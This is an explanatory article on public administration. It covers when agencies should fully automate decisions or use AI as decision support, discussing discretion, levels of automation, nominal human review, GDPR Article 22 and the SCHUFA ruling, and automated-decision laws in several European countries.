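# When to Automate a Decision and When to Use AI as Decision Support

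## The rule and where it comes from

Government agencies make a very large number of decisions about people, such as who gets a building permit, which tax returns to audit, and whether a child should go into foster care. An agency can use artificial intelligence (AI) for these decisions in two broad ways, with many levels of automation in between. Under *full automation*, the system's output takes effect without a human judging the individual case. Under *decision support*, the system gives information or a recommendation to a human, who judges the case and can decide otherwise. Under a widely used rule in public administration, the field that studies how governments carry out policy, tasks that need little discretion suit full automation, but AI should only support a human when the task is unstructured, data are scarce, or the outcome is hard to define.

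Young, Bullock and Lecy (2019) set out the rule in *Artificial Discretion as a Tool of Governance*, a public administration journal article. In *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance*, Goldsmith and Yang (2025) cite the article for the view that AI reduces discretion in routine activities and can improve decisions in complex cases.

*Discretion* here means a decision-maker's freedom to choose among the answers the rules permit. Goldsmith and Yang take their definition from Davis, who in 1969 described it as a public officer's freedom to choose among courses of action and inaction within the limits of the office. In 1980 Lipsky applied the idea to "street-level bureaucrats", the frontline staff who deal with citizens directly. These staff cannot carry out policy without judgement, because their rules are often ambiguous or contradictory.

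When agencies computerised, researchers disagreed about what would happen to that judgement. Bovens and Zouridis argued in 2002 that software would take it over, while others found that officials kept their discretion and used it with better information. Goldsmith and Yang report evidence for both views and a consensus that the effect depends heavily on the task and its context. In a conference paper on replacing human decisions with AI, Bullock (2018, in *Reforming Administration*) took up Bovens and Zouridis's work. A year later, the three co-authors tried to identify which features of a task matter.

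### The conditions

Young and colleagues call automation "appropriate" for tasks that need relatively little discretion. It saves money, and people tend to do dull, repetitive work badly. Bullock and Young (2020), two of the three, wrote *Risk Management in the AI Era* a year later. They expect AI to do such tasks faster than officials, with fewer errors and at a lower unit cost.

Wide variation in the quality of human decisions is a reason to automate regardless of how simple the task is. Two caseworkers may read the same file and reach different answers, and one caseworker may decide differently at the end of a tiring day. Bullock and Young point out that a system that performs well enough on average can outperform unassisted officials across a whole agency, even if the best officials are better than the system.

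Three conditions favour decision support instead: an unstructured task, scarce data, and outcomes that are hard to define. An *unstructured task* is one for which nobody has written down a procedure leading from inputs to answer. Management researchers had this idea long before 2019. *Scarce data* means too few relevant past cases with known outcomes to train a system, to test it, or both. An agency with large archives can still have too few such cases because of *selective labels*, which means it sees outcomes only for cases decided one way. A court, for example, never learns whether a jailed defendant would have reoffended if released. When an outcome is hard to define, an agency that builds a system anyway needs a *proxy*, a measurable quantity used in place of the outcome that matters. For example, new reports to a child protection hotline might stand in for harm to a child.

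In the original wording, Young and colleagues say only that decision support "can improve discretion" under the three conditions, and they do not rule out automation. Bullock and Young go further, arguing that automation becomes less feasible as discretion rises, partly because the tasks are complex and partly because the public and the agencies will resist giving machines the final say. But they add that AI would not necessarily decide such cases worse than people do.

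The conditions can also conflict. Bullock and Young recommend decision support for foster care placement because they class it as a task of medium discretion. Yet Young and colleagues mention foster care alongside the uneven quality of decisions between managers when they list problems AI might fix. If caseworkers differ widely over placements, that inconsistency favours automation, while the medium level of discretion favours decision support. The rule does not specify which condition takes priority, though Bullock and Young come close to an answer when they call the degree of discretion "the strongest determinant" of how to use AI.

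### Artificial discretion and the decision task

Young and colleagues coined the term *artificial discretion* for the use of AI to augment or automate administrative discretion. The term covers both decision support, such as a risk score that a judge reads before sentencing, and automation, such as a system that grants permits by itself. Young and colleagues hoped it would help governments reduce inaccurate predictions, inconsistent decisions, bias, corruption, and the labour cost of semi-routine work such as processing permit applications.

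For their analysis, Bullock and Young treat discretion as carrying out tasks that require nontrivial decisions, and they tie its amount to uncertainty. A task takes little or no discretion if an agency can specify every step in advance, and it takes more as the situation becomes more variable. This differs somewhat from what Davis meant, because an official may have wide legal freedom in a matter whose best answer is easy to predict, and very little in one where the facts are unclear.

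The rule applies to a *decision task*, meaning a single occasion when someone with authority must choose. A job or a department is therefore too large to classify. Bullock and Young note that executives do some highly routine work and that frontline staff often face situations no procedure anticipated. Taken literally, the definition even allows an agency to divide one stream of cases, as in *deferral*, where a system decides some cases itself and passes the rest to a human.

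The examples in both works are broader than the definition because they are types of task, not single occasions. Young and colleagues' examples range from narrow and constrained tasks, such as issuing parking tickets, to open-ended and largely unstructured ones, such as designing policies and programmes. Police intervention in a domestic dispute falls between these, with procedures informing a wider set of choices. They also sort tasks by whether they occur with an individual official, within an organisation, or among institutions. Bullock and Young combine the two scales and give the following examples and recommendations.

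| Where the task occurs | Low discretion | Medium discretion | High discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual official | Data entry, licences and permits | Foster care placement, sentencing and parole | Emergency response |
| Organisation | Running facilities | Hiring, performance management | Goal setting, strategic planning |
| Institutions | Statutory obligations | Policy formulation | Crisis response and management |
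| Suggested use of AI | Automation | Decision support, predictive analytics | Generating new data, simplifying complex data, finding relationships |

People tend to leave out the right-hand column when they repeat the rule. For the tasks that require the most discretion, Bullock and Young want AI to gather data and find patterns, and people to make the moral choices. They argue that after a disaster, the public needs a person to hold accountable, whether or not the response was adequate.

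Deciding which column a task belongs in takes judgement. Policy design is at the open-ended extreme of the 2019 examples, but policy formulation is in the middle column of the 2020 table. Bullock and Young concede that the three columns are arbitrary divisions of a continuum. Even a parking ticket can be hard to place, since it stops being routine if the car belongs to a doctor attending an emergency.

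### The comparison with an unaided official

Young and colleagues judge whether artificial discretion is an improvement by comparing it with a public administrator who does the same task in the same setting without AI. By this standard, a system that makes mistakes may still be worth having if the officials it would replace make more.

Comparing each use of AI with the unaided official does not show which use is better, although the rule is supposed to help an agency choose between them. Suppose, with invented figures, that officials alone get 80 cases in 100 right, officials with a system's advice get 84, and the system alone gets 88. Automation and support both pass the test, but support is the worse of the two. With other figures, support would be better. Researchers use the term *complementarity* when a human and an AI together do better than either does alone, and detecting it requires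 comparing all three.

Whether advice helps depends on what officials do with it. An *override*, a human decision that departs from the system's recommendation, can correct an error or introduce a new one. *Automation bias*, the tendency to accept a system's output without enough checking, prevents both kinds of override. Bullock and Young warn that if an agency's managers punish staff for departing from the recommendation, a support tool in effect replaces the decision-maker, which amounts to automation.

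Some uses of AI have no unaided official to compare with. Young and colleagues expect AI to make possible tasks that governments cannot perform today, and they acknowledge that such uses complicate any argument based on cost savings.

### Five criteria

Young and colleagues judge artificial discretion by five criteria from Salamon's 2002 book *The Tools of Government*. In this tradition, a "tool" is a method of organising collective action on a public problem. *The New Governance* (Salamon 2001) lists grants, loan guarantees and vouchers among the common tools. The criteria therefore come from the study of whole government programmes, and Young and colleagues apply them to single decisions.

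Effectiveness is the degree of success in meeting an objective set in advance. Bullock and Young advise agencies to set an acceptable failure rate before adopting a system, counting both wrong choices and missed right ones. They recommend then testing the system against current practice in a small trial or, better, a controlled experiment. Young and colleagues expect AI to often be more effective than humans at tasks that require little discretion.

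Efficiency is output per unit of input. Young and colleagues expect a system to be more efficient than human labour at any task it can complete, whatever the level of discretion, because each additional decision costs almost nothing. Designing the system has a fixed cost, so automation usually saves money only at high volume. A system that costs $500,000 to build and saves $5 a decision breaks even after 100,000 decisions. Bullock and Young would give efficiency less weight than the other criteria, since an agency on a tight budget may choose a cheap system that does the job badly.

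Equity can mean treating all members of the public equally or redistributing in favour of disadvantaged people. Agencies train their systems on records of past decisions, and a system good at finding patterns will also pick up the prejudice in those decisions. Bullock and Young cite criminal justice tools that recommended harsher treatment for Black defendants than for white ones, even when other strong predictors pointed to a higher risk among the white defendants. The two works differ slightly on the standard for judging a system. Young and colleagues would compare it with both full equality and the alternatives. Bullock and Young would compare it with the current performance of the agency and its staff, which they stress is already unequal.

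Manageability is how easy a tool is to set up and run. Automation gives elected politicians more control because fewer officials stand between a policy and its execution. But software is so easy to scale that it encourages overambitious projects, and a contractor's intellectual property rights may stop the agency from inspecting what it bought. Bullock and Young add that a neural network, unlike an official, cannot be relied on to explain its decisions.

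Political feasibility covers whether the public and politically active groups regard a use of AI as legitimate, and whether there is enough political will to adopt it. It does not follow the rule's ordering neatly. Bullock and Young expect bitter conflict over automating low-discretion jobs, because people lose work and public-sector unions are strong. They expect less resistance on those grounds to an AI tool that processes data in a disaster, where discretion is highest, because it doesn't replace any workers.

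### An unknown boundary

Of the five criteria, effectiveness gives the clearest reason to stop automating as discretion rises. Young and colleagues say it is unclear at what level of discretion AI's effectiveness begins to decline and a human is likely to remain better. They advise organisations to be careful, especially with automation. Bullock and Young call the boundary "a moving target" and consider it a strong assumption that people will outperform AI indefinitely on any given task.

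The boundary between automating a decision and supporting it may not lie on a smooth scale. Bullock, Young and Wang (2020) compared the use of AI in health insurance auditing and in policing. They found that AI's effect on discretion does not change at a steady rate, or always in the same direction, from agencies built around frontline staff to agencies built around computer systems. They studied the form of the agency, not the quality of its decisions, so their result does not locate the boundary. But it is a reason not to assume that each step along such a scale has a predictable effect.

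Anastasopoulos (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Bureaucratic Discretion, and Democratic Administration*, instead treats the choice between automation and decision support as constitutional and asks which decisions must stay under human control because they involve fairness, equity or rights. Under this approach, greater accuracy alone does not justify giving a system a larger role.

Young and colleagues wrote the rule for systems trained on an agency's own records, before government offices began using general-purpose language models. Bullock and Young explain that neural networks at the time needed trial-and-error training on relevant data before they could perform reliably, and that more data made them better. Two of the conditions for decision support, scarce data and an undefined outcome, closely fit such networks, because training them requires enough examples and a correct answer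 to train towards.

A language model is already trained on a large body of general text, so it can read a case file and a policy manual and propose a decision without having seen any of the agency's past cases. Goldsmith and Yang stress that officials with no technical training can question and refine its answers in ordinary language, which they think may improve human judgement without replacing it. Because the model can propose decisions without past cases, an agency can also attempt full automation on tasks where a 2019-style system would have had nothing to learn from. The agency still needs past cases with known outcomes to find out how often the model is right.

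## What separates full automation from decision support

An agency that follows the rule chooses between full automation and decision support, and official guidance often treats these as the only two options. *AI Ethics and Governance in Practice* (Leslie, Rincón and colleagues, 2023), a workbook for British civil servants, defines an AI system partly as one that "either assists or replaces" human judgement. Some of its examples fit neither word well, such as a system that sorts visa applications by fraud risk to help determine how much human oversight each gets. The system does not grant or refuse visas, but an applicant it rates as high risk may get a much stricter review than one it rates as low risk.

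### Stages and levels

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) give a finer description from human factors, the study of how people work with machines. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* is a framework for deciding which functions to automate and how far. It has four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and acting on the choice. Under this framework, a designer can set each stage separately, at any level from fully manual to fully automatic. For example, a benefits office might let software collect applicants' income records and calculate a provisional entitlement, leave the award to an officer, and then have the software pay the money.

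The scale for the choosing stage has ten levels. At the lower levels, the computer lists the options, narrows them down, or suggests one. At level five, it carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level six, it gives the human a limited time to veto the suggestion and then acts. At higher levels, it acts first, and the human finds out afterwards or not at all. Levels five and six may look almost the same on a screen, but if a distracted official doesn't respond, the computer does nothing at level five and acts at level six.

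The three researchers wanted designers to choose a level of automation mainly by its effects on the person, including workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and loss of skill. They wrote that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". For example, an officer who used to write decisions and now approves them has a different job, and may be bad at it even if they wrote decisions well.

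*Impacts of the Use of Machine Learning on Work Design* (Crowston and Bolici, 2020) uses the four stages to define decision support and full automation. In decision support, the system gathers and analyses the information and recommends one or more actions, and a human makes the final choice. In full automation, the system handles every case through all four stages, though people still set its parameters, monitor its performance and may step in. Crowston and Bolici place "blended decision making" between the two, where the system handles some cases and defers the rest to a human.

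| Arrangement | Gathering | Analysing | Choosing | Acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official with a searchable archive | Human and machine | Human | Human | Human |
| Judge who reads a risk score | Human and machine | Human and machine | Human | Human |
| Officer who approves machine drafts | Machine | Machine | Human, offered one option | Machine |
| Bank that applies a cut-off to a bought-in credit score | Machine | Machine, at another company | Human on paper | Human or machine |
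| Automatic permit system | Machine | Machine | Machine | Machine |

The judge and the officer both count as users of decision support, but the officer's arrangement is much closer to the automatic permit system because the two differ in only one cell.

### An officer with 300 drafts a day

In a hypothetical licensing office, software reads each application, checks it against the rules and drafts a decision. An officer looks at the draft and clicks to approve it, and the software sends the letter. The officer gets through 300 drafts in a working day of seven and a half hours, which leaves 90 seconds for each if the officer takes no breaks.

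This is decision support under Crowston and Bolici's definition, because the officer makes the final selection. Whether the officer really judges the cases depends on what they know, how much time they have, and what happens when they disagree with the system.

An officer who sees only the draft can check its reasoning but not its facts. If the software misread the applicant's income, the rest of the draft will be consistent with the wrong figure. To notice the mistake, the officer needs the original documents, including any the software treated as irrelevant. They also need to know roughly how reliable the recommendation is. Crowston and Bolici note that machine learning systems mostly produce probabilities. But in a finished draft, a recommendation the system rated at 55% may read as confidently as one it rated at 99%.

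The number of drafts an officer handles per day does little by itself to show whether the officer is making the decisions, because some decisions take much longer than others. In 90 seconds, an officer can easily confirm that a form is signed and the fee has arrived, but can't read a 20-page file and decide whether someone is fit to run a care home. It is more useful to compare the time spent on each draft with the time the officer would need to reach a decision from the documents alone. If that would take 20 minutes, an officer with 90 seconds must be relying on the draft for most of the judgement.

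The officer must also be free to reject the recommendation. That requires at least formal authority, which managers can cancel by punishing staff who depart from the recommendation, as Bullock and Young warned. Office routines can have a similar effect. If an approval takes 90 seconds but a rejection requires a new decision that takes 20 minutes, each rejection takes as long as about 13 approvals. An officer with a daily target of 300 cases then has a good reason not to look for faults.

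When reviewers lack the knowledge, time or freedom to judge a case, human review is nominal, and they sign the decision without having judged it. In *Germany*, a survey of German law on automated administrative decisions, Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer (2026) fear that automation bias will lead officials who use decision support to stop exercising the discretion the law gives them. They also report that many public bodies already use decision support, which German law does little to restrict, and that fully automated systems are rare, partly because the legal conditions for them are restrictive. A German agency therefore has a legal incentive to keep an officer in the process even if the officer contributes nothing.

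Nominal review is hard to detect from approval rates, because a very high rate is as consistent with good software as with an inattentive officer. If 1% of the drafts are wrong, a perfect reviewer rejects three of the 300 and approves 99%, while a reviewer who reads nothing approves 100%. An agency could tell them apart by adding some drafts with known errors and counting how many the officer rejects.

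### Article 22 and the bought-in credit score

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The preamble's two examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human intervention.

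An organisation may fully automate such a decision only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention afterwards, give their point of view and contest the decision.

Article 22 covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so its scope depends on how that word is interpreted. If any human participation took a decision outside Article 22, an organisation could avoid the provision by having an employee approve each automated decision without reviewing it. A bought-in credit score raises a related problem, because one company produces the score and another acts on it. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on such a case in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023),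 its first interpretation of Article 22. Lawyers usually call it the SCHUFA judgment, after the German credit agency involved.

A lender refused a consumer, OQ, a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. OQ asked the agency for her data and asked it to delete entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her that her score was 85.96% (Genicot, 2023, *To Score Is to Decide*) and described its methods in broad terms. It refused to disclose the factors and their weights, calling them trade secrets, and said that its clients made the actual decisions. Hesse's data protection authority rejected OQ's complaint. She appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether producing the score was itself an automated decision.

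The CJEU held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision when the lender draws strongly on the score. The judges considered three conditions: there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects. They read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA calculated its scores automatically. On the third condition, they relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases", and concluded that the score played a "determining role".

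Of the four stages, SCHUFA carried out the analysis and the lender made the choice. The judges treated the analysis as the decision because the lender's choice hardly ever changed the result. They also wanted to close a gap that would arise if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision. OQ could not then demand an explanation of the score from SCHUFA, and the lender generally lacked the information to give one. Under the ruling, scoring of this kind is unlawful unless one of the three exceptions applies, even if the person affected does not invoke Article 22.

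The CJEU took the phrase "in almost all cases" from the Wiesbaden court and did not examine any lending records. Its ruling sets no threshold for how often a lender must depart from a score before the score stops being decisive, so it is unclear whether departing from it for one applicant in 20 would be enough or whether it would take one in three.

It is also unclear how far the reasoning applies to an officer who approves drafts from the agency's own software. The argument that the software plays a determining role would apply if the officer approves nearly every draft. The argument about missing information is weaker, since the agency runs the software and can be asked to explain it. Genicot expects the ruling to matter wherever one body, public or private, uses a score produced by another.

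### Objections to a test of influence

Genicot welcomes the judgment but thinks it will be difficult to apply. The same score may count as a decision at a bank that treats it as the only criterion but not at one that weighs it with other evidence. SCHUFA has to give people certain information before it processes their data, when it may not yet know how its clients will use the score. Employers and insurers also buy credit scores, which adds to the uncertainty. Genicot suggests that one solution would be to treat every credit agency score as a decision. The US Fair Credit Reporting Act already requires agencies to disclose scores to consumers on request, for a reasonable fee, regardless of how the scores are later used.

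A commentator whom Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer cite offers a sharper criticism, arguing that the CJEU meant to strengthen people's protection but weakened it by giving up a clear criterion. The commentator reasons that whether a human took part in a decision is an objective question, but how much the human influenced it is much less certain and may be hard to prove.

The critics are right that the test is difficult to apply, though the older criterion is clear largely because it is easy to satisfy. A bank could meet it by having a clerk confirm each refusal. Much of the difficulty comes from who holds the evidence. A lender can count how many applicants below its cut-off received loans, and a regulator can ask for the figures, but SCHUFA usually cannot see them. The test is therefore easier to apply to a lender's past conduct than to a credit agency's duties in advance, and Genicot's proposal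 would remove the problem with the agency's duties.

Using influence as the measure has a further weakness. If the score is very accurate, a clerk who judges every application carefully may still agree with it 98 times in 100. A test based only on how often the outcome follows the score would not distinguish this clerk from one who copies the score.

### The Finnish and British tests

Finnish administrative law relies on the more formal criterion. The Finnish Patent and Registration Office (PRH) considers decision-making automated when it processes an application without an officer verifying and approving the decision. When its software prepares a draft that an officer verifies and finalises before making the decision, PRH classes the software's role as assistance.

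The classification has legal consequences in Finland, where legislation in force since May 2023 requires authorities to disclose their automated decision-making procedures. The Finnish Patent and Registration Office (PRH) publishes a decision setting out the conditions for such a procedure before deploying it. An authority may automate a decision only if the case needs no individual consideration, or if an officer has already verified and approved the matters that do. An officer can therefore settle the point that needs judgement first and leave the rest of the case to the software.

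The officer with 300 drafts would probably count as assisted under the Finnish approach. Agencies can follow this rule easily because they can see from their own workflow which procedures are automated. But PRH's description requires the officer to verify the draft, not just release it, and an officer with 90 seconds and no access to the documents arguably does not verify it. The GDPR also binds Finland, so a procedure that counts as assistance under national law could still fall under Article 22 if the draft in effect determines the outcome.

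The United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with provisions that have been in force since February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision results from *profiling*, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or likely behaviour. The Act does not otherwise define "meaningful", but ministers can make regulations on which kinds of involvement qualify.

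The British wording suits the careful clerk better than a test of influence does, because a person can be meaningfully involved and still agree with the score nearly every time. It also covers the officer who clicks through drafts without reading them. For the bank, the reference to profiling brings the British test closer to the SCHUFA judgment, since a decision that follows almost entirely from a credit score is largely based on profiling. But someone has to find out what the clerk or officer actually did, which requires evidence about access to documents, time per case and freedom to disagree.

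Whether a decision counts as solely automated has fewer legal consequences in Britain than it used to. The 2025 Act generally permits solely automated decisions that have significant effects, provided the organisation informs people about them and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter restrictions remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin. A British agency with a nominal reviewer may therefore be allowed to automate the decision openly with these safeguards.

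### Proposed changes to Article 22

The EU may also loosen its rule, although the change under discussion has become smaller. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights organisations, objected that under the package Article 22 would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. The first compromise draft from the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, appeared to drop this structural change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026).

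A later draft kept the prohibition but clarified the exception for contracts. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a note from April, explains that automation can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made the decision. At present, someone refused a loan might argue that automation cannot be necessary when a clerk could have read the application. The clarification would remove that argument, but the bank would still have to offer human intervention on request.

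The governments agreed their negotiating position on the whole package on 21 October 2026, but none of it is law yet. Negotiations cannot begin until the European Parliament settles its own position, and its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, as Rijo (2026) reports in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects Parliament's position in February 2027. Until the two institutions agree on a text and it takes effect, the existing Article 22 applies, as the CJEU interpreted it in the SCHUFA case.

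## What makes a task low in discretion

Under the rule, whether an agency should automate a task depends largely on how much discretion the task involves. Laws in some European countries similarly allow full automation only where an official would have no discretion, or no need to consider the individual case. Agencies therefore need to recognise low-discretion tasks, which can be difficult because people use "discretion" for different kinds of judgement, and software handles some of them much better than others.

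### Choosing a result, applying a vague term and finding the facts

Strictly speaking, officials have discretion when the rules, correctly applied, leave them more than one lawful answer. Suppose a council *may* waive a late fee for tenants in serious hardship. The official can lawfully waive the fee for such a tenant or charge it.

If the council *must* waive the fee for such tenants, the official can no longer choose whether to waive it, but still has to decide whether this tenant's hardship is serious. Two reasonable officials may disagree about that, yet the law treats one of them as wrong, and a court can usually correct the mistake.

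The official also has to find out what happened. The tenant may write that she lost her job in March, while her employer says it was May. The official has to decide whom to believe, and even a perfect definition of serious hardship would not help with that.

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin drew a related distinction in the 1960s. A sergeant ordered to pick any five men for a patrol has discretion in a strong sense, while one ordered to pick the five most experienced has it only in a weak sense, because he must meet a standard, though applying it takes judgement.

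German administrative lawyers have separate terms for these freedoms. *Ermessen* is the freedom to choose a result once the legal conditions for acting are met. *Beurteilungsspielraum*, or margin of appreciation, is a limited freedom to interpret a vague term, which courts respect in matters such as exam marking. The agency has no such margin with most vague terms, so a court may replace the agency's interpretation with its own.

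Bullock and Young measure discretion by how far an agency can specify the steps of a task in advance. Their measure is much broader than *Ermessen* because it counts both vague terms and disputed facts as sources of discretion. A lawyer may therefore find no discretion in a decision that a public administration researcher would rate as high in discretion.

### A housing benefit claim

A hypothetical benefit scheme pays a household's monthly rent minus half of any income above a threshold, which is €1,000 for a single person and €1,500 for a couple. Anna pays €800 in rent and earns €1,200. If she counts as single, she receives 800 − 0.5 × (1,200 − 1,000) = €700. Her boyfriend David earns €1,800. If the two "live together", the office counts both incomes, and the benefit falls to 800 − 0.5 × (3,000 − 1,500) = €50.

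The law sets the monthly payment at either €700 or €50, so the officer can't choose the amount, and a programmer could write the formula in minutes. But the €650 difference depends on whether Anna and David live together. David sleeps at Anna's flat four nights a week and buys most of the groceries, but he keeps his own flat across town and they have no joint account.

British officials often face this question because benefit law treats an unmarried couple as one unit if they live together as a married couple would. Officials use a list of signposts that the High Court endorsed in 1982. These include whether the two share a household, how stable the relationship is, whether they support each other financially, whether they have children, and how they present themselves in public. The signposts have no fixed weights, so two officers with identical notes on Anna and David could reach different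 answers.

The notes may also be wrong. Anna gave the figure of four nights, but a neighbour has told the office that David is there every night. An officer could visit or ask for David's electricity bills, but would then have to judge whether a low bill means he lives elsewhere or is just careful with the heating.

A conventional computer program can handle such a claim only if someone replaces these questions with simpler ones. The online form could ask Anna to tick a box if she lives with a partner, which leaves her to interpret the law when she has €650 a month at stake. The program could check the population register and treat people with different addresses as single. Or the office could decide that four nights a week counts as living together, though it would still need a reliable source for the number of nights. Australia's Robodebt scheme made this kind of substitution when it estimated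 people's fortnightly earnings from annual averages.

Most claims are easier than Anna's. If 1,000 people apply and 900 of them live alone, with no sign of a partner, those 900 decisions may be mechanical. Since the rule applies to individual decision tasks, an agency could automate those claims and leave the others to officers, but it first needs a way to identify the difficult ones.

### Germany's ban on discretion

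German federal law has allowed fully automated administrative decisions since 2017. Under section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act (Lexmea's online edition, *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*), an authority may issue a decision entirely automatically if a legal provision permits it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of appreciation. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer add that the decision must be suitable for automation. They found only a few practical examples, such as broadcasting fee notices and motor vehicle registration. Some scholars also count traffic lights, because a red light is a legally binding order that no official gives in person.

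The ban covers decisions where the official may choose the result, but many decisions that depend on vague terms fall outside it. As Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer explain, a decision can depend on whether there is a "prevailing public interest" and still involve no discretion in the legal sense, because a court can fully review the agency's answer. Some German scholars want to read section 35a as banning the automation of these decisions too, since the algorithms that agencies use cannot handle them, but the legislative history does not support that reading. Read literally, the ban might also not cover a decision about whether two people live together, for the same reason, and opponents of automation would have to argue on other grounds that it is unsuitable.

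In other cases the ban may be too strict. An agency can issue internal guidelines that require its officials to use their discretion in a particular way, for example by always waiving the late fee for tenants below a certain income. The law still contains the word "may", but the official has nothing left to choose. The facts of a case can also leave only one lawful option. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer describe the guidelines as a borderline case and report that automation may be lawful where only one option remains.

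The German tax and social codes instead permit automatic decisions as long as there is no reason for an official to handle the individual case. German housing benefit falls under the social code, so an office could automate the claims of people who plainly live alone and give Anna's to an official. This test fits the problem better than section 35a because it covers vague terms and doubtful facts as well as choices of result. Its weakness is that someone has to decide what counts as a reason.

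In tax, software makes much of that decision. A risk management system flags unusual returns for officials to check, using criteria that the authorities keep secret. Officials also check a random sample, and taxpayers can ask for a human by filling in a special field on the return. The field is useful because a taxpayer may know of something odd that the system can't detect. Under the social code and the Administrative Procedure Act, agencies must also consider relevant facts that a person reports and the automatic procedure would miss, but neither law specifies how to ask for such a check.

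Several German states have copied section 35a, but Bavaria has not. Its Digital Act of 2022 does not ban automating discretionary decisions, so authorities have more room to choose which tasks to automate. They must regularly check that their decision-making algorithms are appropriate, objective and cost-effective, and must offer people advice and hearings without a computer.

According to Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer, when an agency misclassifies a task and automates a decision in breach of section 35a, scholars tend to regard the decision as unlawful but still valid until someone has it set aside. If the decision required real discretion, it may even be void, because nobody exercised that discretion. The federal legislature can also depart from section 35a by authorising the automation of a discretionary task in a more specific law, so the section works partly as a warning to legislators.

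### Finland and Sweden

The Finnish rules of 2023 are closer to the German tax and social codes than to section 35a, because they depend on whether a matter needs case-by-case consideration. Traficom, the transport and communications agency, automates a decision only if nothing in the information or the grounds for the decision needs separate investigation. Otherwise, an official decides. Officials also handle all requests for an administrative review, including reviews of automated decisions.

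Traficom defines the operating procedure and processing rules for automated decisions, then assesses and documents the rules before a procedure goes live. It does not use learning AI to make these decisions. PRH, the patent and registration office, bases its automated decisions on rules that come from legislation or from "established decisional practice". Using established practice as a source of rules allows an agency to reduce the discretion in a task without a change in the law. If officers have resolved the same question the same way for ten years, the office can write down their answer as a rule and automate the cases it covers.

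Whether that is a good idea depends on why the officers agreed. They may have learned from experience that one answer is right, or they may have copied each other, and the written rule would look the same either way.

Sweden's general law has no comparable condition. Under section 28 of the Administrative Procedure Act of 2017, one official may make a decision alone, several may make it together, or the agency may make it automatically. The provision does not mention discretion, vague terms or the type of technology. Swedish agencies still have to investigate cases properly, treat people objectively and give reasons, and Article 22 of the GDPR applies to them. These duties may make it impractical to automate the decision on a claim like Anna's, but the agency has to judge whether they do.

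### Austria's 2026 bill

Austria has now moved closer to the Swedish approach, with more safeguards. Until the reform, its general administrative procedure law required a human official to approve every written decision, even when a computer produced thousands of them, although special laws allowed exceptions. The government's reform bill (*Regierungsvorlage*) adds a section 18a on fully automated decisions. It requires a matter to be suitable for full automation given its facts, the legal questions and the state of technology, but does not ban automating decisions that involve discretion.

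The Austrian government explained the omission in its notes to the bill. It considers a matter clearly suitable for automation if it is a typical mass procedure that the law largely determines, with hardly any questions of interpretation. But discretion and vague legal terms do not in themselves rule out automation. The government cites scholars who think an authority may automate a discretionary decision if it can settle in advance, for example by decree, how to use its discretion. For decisions with a simple structure, officials could work out the possible types of case beforehand and base the program on them.

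The lower house passed the reform on 23 September 2026, according to the parliamentary press release *Nationalrat schafft rechtliche Grundlagen für KI in Verwaltungsverfahren* (APA-OTS, 2026). The upper house approved it on 8 October, according to *KI in Verwaltungsverfahren* (APA-OTS, 2026). The opposition parties voted against it in the upper house. Under the bill, the changes take effect once the official gazette publishes them.

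Alexander Pröll, the state secretary for digitalisation, told the lower house that full automation was meant for tasks such as fee notices and general subsidies, within clear limits. These are low in discretion by any definition, but the suitability test covers much more. Süleyman Zorba of the Greens objected that the competent authority, not parliament, would decide where to use automation. Under the bill, the highest authority in a field selects which matters to automate by ordinance, and if it does not, the agency can issue an ordinance itself. An agency that wants to save money can therefore judge whether its own tasks are suitable, unless a more specific law prevents it.

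The bill has several safeguards against bad choices. An agency must be able to understand the system well enough, test it before use, intervene in the process and check the results continuously. If a person objects to an automated decision within two weeks of receiving it, the decision lapses and a human has to make a new one. Anna has no reason to object to a mistake in her favour. But if a mistake harms her, and she notices it in time and knows she can object, this right could protect her better than a ban on discretion.

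Much of the Austrian debate concerned the type of AI. In the notes, the government distinguishes rule-based systems, whose output for a given input is fixed in advance, from machine learning, whose results are often hard to trace or predict exactly. It would allow both, with stricter requirements for machine learning. Veit Dengler, an independent member of the lower house, wanted a clear separation between conventional automation and generative AI. *Offener Brief AVG*, an open letter on the reform from the digital rights group epicenter.works, accepts full automation for clearly defined, low-risk mass procedures that follow rules. It argues that large language models work fundamentally differently and that the reform takes too little account of this.

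The laws differ both in their tests and in who applies them:

| Law | Condition for full automation | Who selects the tasks or cases |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, section 35a | No discretion and no margin of appreciation | Legislator, by a specific provision |
| German tax code | No reason for an official to handle the case | Tax authority, helped by risk software |
| German social code | No reason for an official to handle the case | Agency |
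| Bavaria | Regular checks of the algorithm | Agency |
| Finland | No case-by-case consideration, or an officer has already dealt with it | Agency, in a published decision |
| Sweden | No special condition in the general law | Agency |
| Austria, section 18a | Suitable facts, legal questions and technology | Highest authority or agency, by ordinance |

### Where the discretion goes

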